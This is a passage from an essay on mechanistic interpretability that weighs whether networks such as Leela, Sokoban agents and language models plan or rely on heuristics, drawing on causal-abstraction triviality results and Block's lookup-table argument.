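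The choice of level matters because different levels support different predictions. If a and b lie almost opposite each other on the circle for a given frequency, their average is close to the centre, so the Pizza should produce only a weak signal at that frequency, while the Clock should not have this weakness. The abstract algorithm leaves out this difference, but it predicts how many frequencies a network needs, which a list of the network's neurons does not.

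By the same standard, describing a network as a planner is useful only if the description predicts something specific, such as which edits will change the network's choice. "It picks the move with the best outcome" is too general, because it describes any strong chess player, however it chooses its moves. The Sokoban kernels can then be local rules at one level of description and parts of a planner at another.

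### Heuristics that compose, and heuristics that compete

The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* states this compatibility as a general hypothesis. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data. Later heuristics can use the outputs of earlier ones, and the post explicitly allows that a network might search or plan by combining heuristics. This claim is weaker than that of Nikankin and colleagues, who describe an unordered collection of rules.

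The weaker claim is harder to refute. Even according to the post, one can break almost anything down into heuristics if the bag can be infinitely large, so some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable. The post's more testable claim is that people will be able to understand the resulting pieces. Its guess is that a single forward pass might involve between a thousand and a million of them.

A later exchange about the hypothesis shows how flexible it is. One participant cited an experiment in which language models decoded shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 1 is the simplest, and a shift of 13 is the most common in text. The models did especially well with 13, as expected if they relied on familiar patterns, but they also did better with 1 than familiarity alone would predict. The participant took this as evidence that the models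 used a general method alongside heuristics. A defender of the hypothesis replied that a model could have rules that turn a into b and b into c, and a limited ability to chain them. Such a chain is also an algorithm, so the remaining disagreement was mainly about what to call it.

Beckmann and Queloz defend a different kind of compatibility. They describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text and shallow shortcuts to circuits that implement general principles. Many of these mechanisms work in parallel on the same question, with little central control. For example, when Claude completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway promotes sports in general and another promotes basketball.

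They support this view with an experiment by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who measured how sharply a model's average error rises when its weights change slightly. Changing weights that many inputs rely on affects the average more than changing weights that matter for only a few. Removing the components with small effects suppressed verbatim recitation and answers from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and answers based on a supplied text. The experiment separates widely shared mechanisms from narrow ones, but it does not test for planning, because a mechanism can be widely shared without using consequences.

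Beckmann and Queloz also cite research on syllogisms in which a circuit for logical form worked correctly, but circuits that respond to whether the premises sound plausible overrode it. Something similar happens in Leela's forgotten puzzles, where the network represents a winning sacrifice but a preference for safe moves then suppresses it.

These cases support the distinction between heuristics and more general mechanisms, because identifying a mixture requires telling its parts apart. They count against the narrower assumption that a whole network must use only one or the other. The forum post's idea is more radical, because a planner made of heuristics is not a mixture. Any proposed mixture therefore raises the question of whether the heuristics compete with the planning or carry it out.

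### When every algorithm fits

The methods for identifying an algorithm pose a further challenge. Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it if the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables is unrestricted. Their proof assumes, among other things, that every layer keeps all information about the input and can lead to every possible output. A flexible enough map can then determine which inputs the patched parts came from and set activations that produce the output expected from the algorithm.

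Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task used sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is Juana. The proposed algorithm determines the order in which the names recur, then picks a name based on that order. With a complex non-linear map, the results of interchange interventions matched this algorithm in 100 percent of cases, even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

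If researchers used such maps on Leela, they could presumably "find" a tree search as easily as a procedure that never looks ahead. An interchange intervention would then provide no evidence about whether Leela plans.

However, the result depends on placing no limits on the maps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear maps failed on the new names. Linear maps tracked the model's ability much more closely during training, although they sometimes did better than the model. The theorem guarantees that a matching map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Good performance on new kinds of input is therefore stronger evidence than a perfect score on familiar ones.

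Philosophers have long discussed similar triviality arguments about what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that many philosophers expected causal requirements to solve the problem. The theorem shows that these requirements are not enough if the translation between system and algorithm is unrestricted.

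Li and colleagues therefore allow only simple maps, and researchers must choose the kind of map in advance. They also count a world model as learned only if no equally simple map could extract it directly from the input. The corresponding control in a test for planning would check whether a simple map can extract the supposed plan directly from the board.

Even simple maps can give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives an example from grammatical agreement in which a network contains an extra neuron that affects nothing. Suppose a researcher chooses a direction at 45 degrees between this inert neuron and the direction that controls whether a word is singular or plural. If two inputs differ only in the inert neuron, by 1, swapping their components along the diagonal changes their values along the controlling direction by one half. The intervention creates this effect, but it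 appears to come from the inert neuron.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the same network and algorithm may also have several acceptable maps. The contrast between planning and heuristics is still meaningful, but a claim about a network's algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies which maps the researchers allowed and which new inputs they tested.

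### A lookup table that behaves like a thinker

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave a classic argument for considering a system's internal organisation as well as its behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person might say in a conversation of limited length. It would behave like an intelligent speaker, but it would only be looking up answers its designers had worked out beforehand. If Block is right, identical behaviour does not imply identical thought. By the same reasoning, a program that looked up the best move for every chess position in a table would play perfectly without looking ahead.

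The obvious objection is that no such machine could exist. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different strings of 20 words, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are nonsense, but even a tiny fraction of them would be too many to store.

This objection does not defeat Block's main point, because a machine need only be possible in principle to show that systems with the same behaviour can differ in internal organisation. Such a machine can be built for small domains. A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares with three possible states each, so a table needs at most 19,683 entries.

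Size matters more for working out what a real network does. If a network answers correctly on far more inputs than it could store, it must exploit some regularity, so it can't just be a lookup table. It could still be a bag of heuristics, since each rule covers many inputs. But as a small set of rules handles more varied situations correctly, the rules must reflect more of the task's structure, and it becomes more likely that a short description generates them.

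Tables and planners also differ in what they can do when the map changes, so the contrast between them isn't merely verbal. For the 4,500 or so intersections in the Manhattan taxi studies, a table with the best next turn for every pair of location and destination would need about 20 million entries. If the city closed one street, someone would have to correct the entry for every trip whose best route had used it. A planner that stores individual streets would need only one correction and could then work out new routes. It could also find routes to a newly built address, for which the table would have no entry.

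### Three positions

If there is a real divide between heuristics and planning, a choice either depends on represented consequences or it doesn't. This view fits Block's machine and the closed street, and it explains why certain edits should affect planners and reactive systems differently. Its defenders have to say where networks such as the Sokoban agent belong, since that agent checks whether a route reaches a target but does not seem to compare the lengths of complete routes. They must also accept that the divide separates mechanisms or individual choices rather than whole networks, since Leela seems to have mechanisms on both sides.

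On another view, the difference is a matter of degree. Beckmann and Queloz cite the AI researcher François Chollet, who sees a continuous spectrum between reusing learned program templates and actual reasoning. Grokking offers some support for this view, because the network that learned modular addition improved abruptly on new sums even though its general circuit had formed gradually while the memorised answers were still there. A network can also combine planning and separate rules in any proportion. In the earlier example with two edits, planning gave a score difference of 4 and separate rules gave −16, so a network that averaged them equally would end at −6.

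Anyone who places heuristics and planning on a single spectrum must say what it measures. Description length measures organisation, and the gaze heuristic would score well on it. The number of steps a network looks ahead and the share of its choices that depend on consequences each measure something else. A network can move up one of these scales without moving on the others, so a single spectrum is too simple.

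Those who reject the contrast between heuristics and planning are right about the evidence from single neurons. The adder shows that narrow rules and selective damage are compatible with an exact algorithm, and modular addition shows that two accurate descriptions of the same network can seem to conflict. But if "heuristics" covers any arrangement of simple parts, then every network is a bag of heuristics, and calling it one predicts nothing. To make more than a point about definitions, they would have to explain why two systems that otherwise behave the same should respond so differently when a street closes, without relying on the distinction between storing answers and working out consequences.
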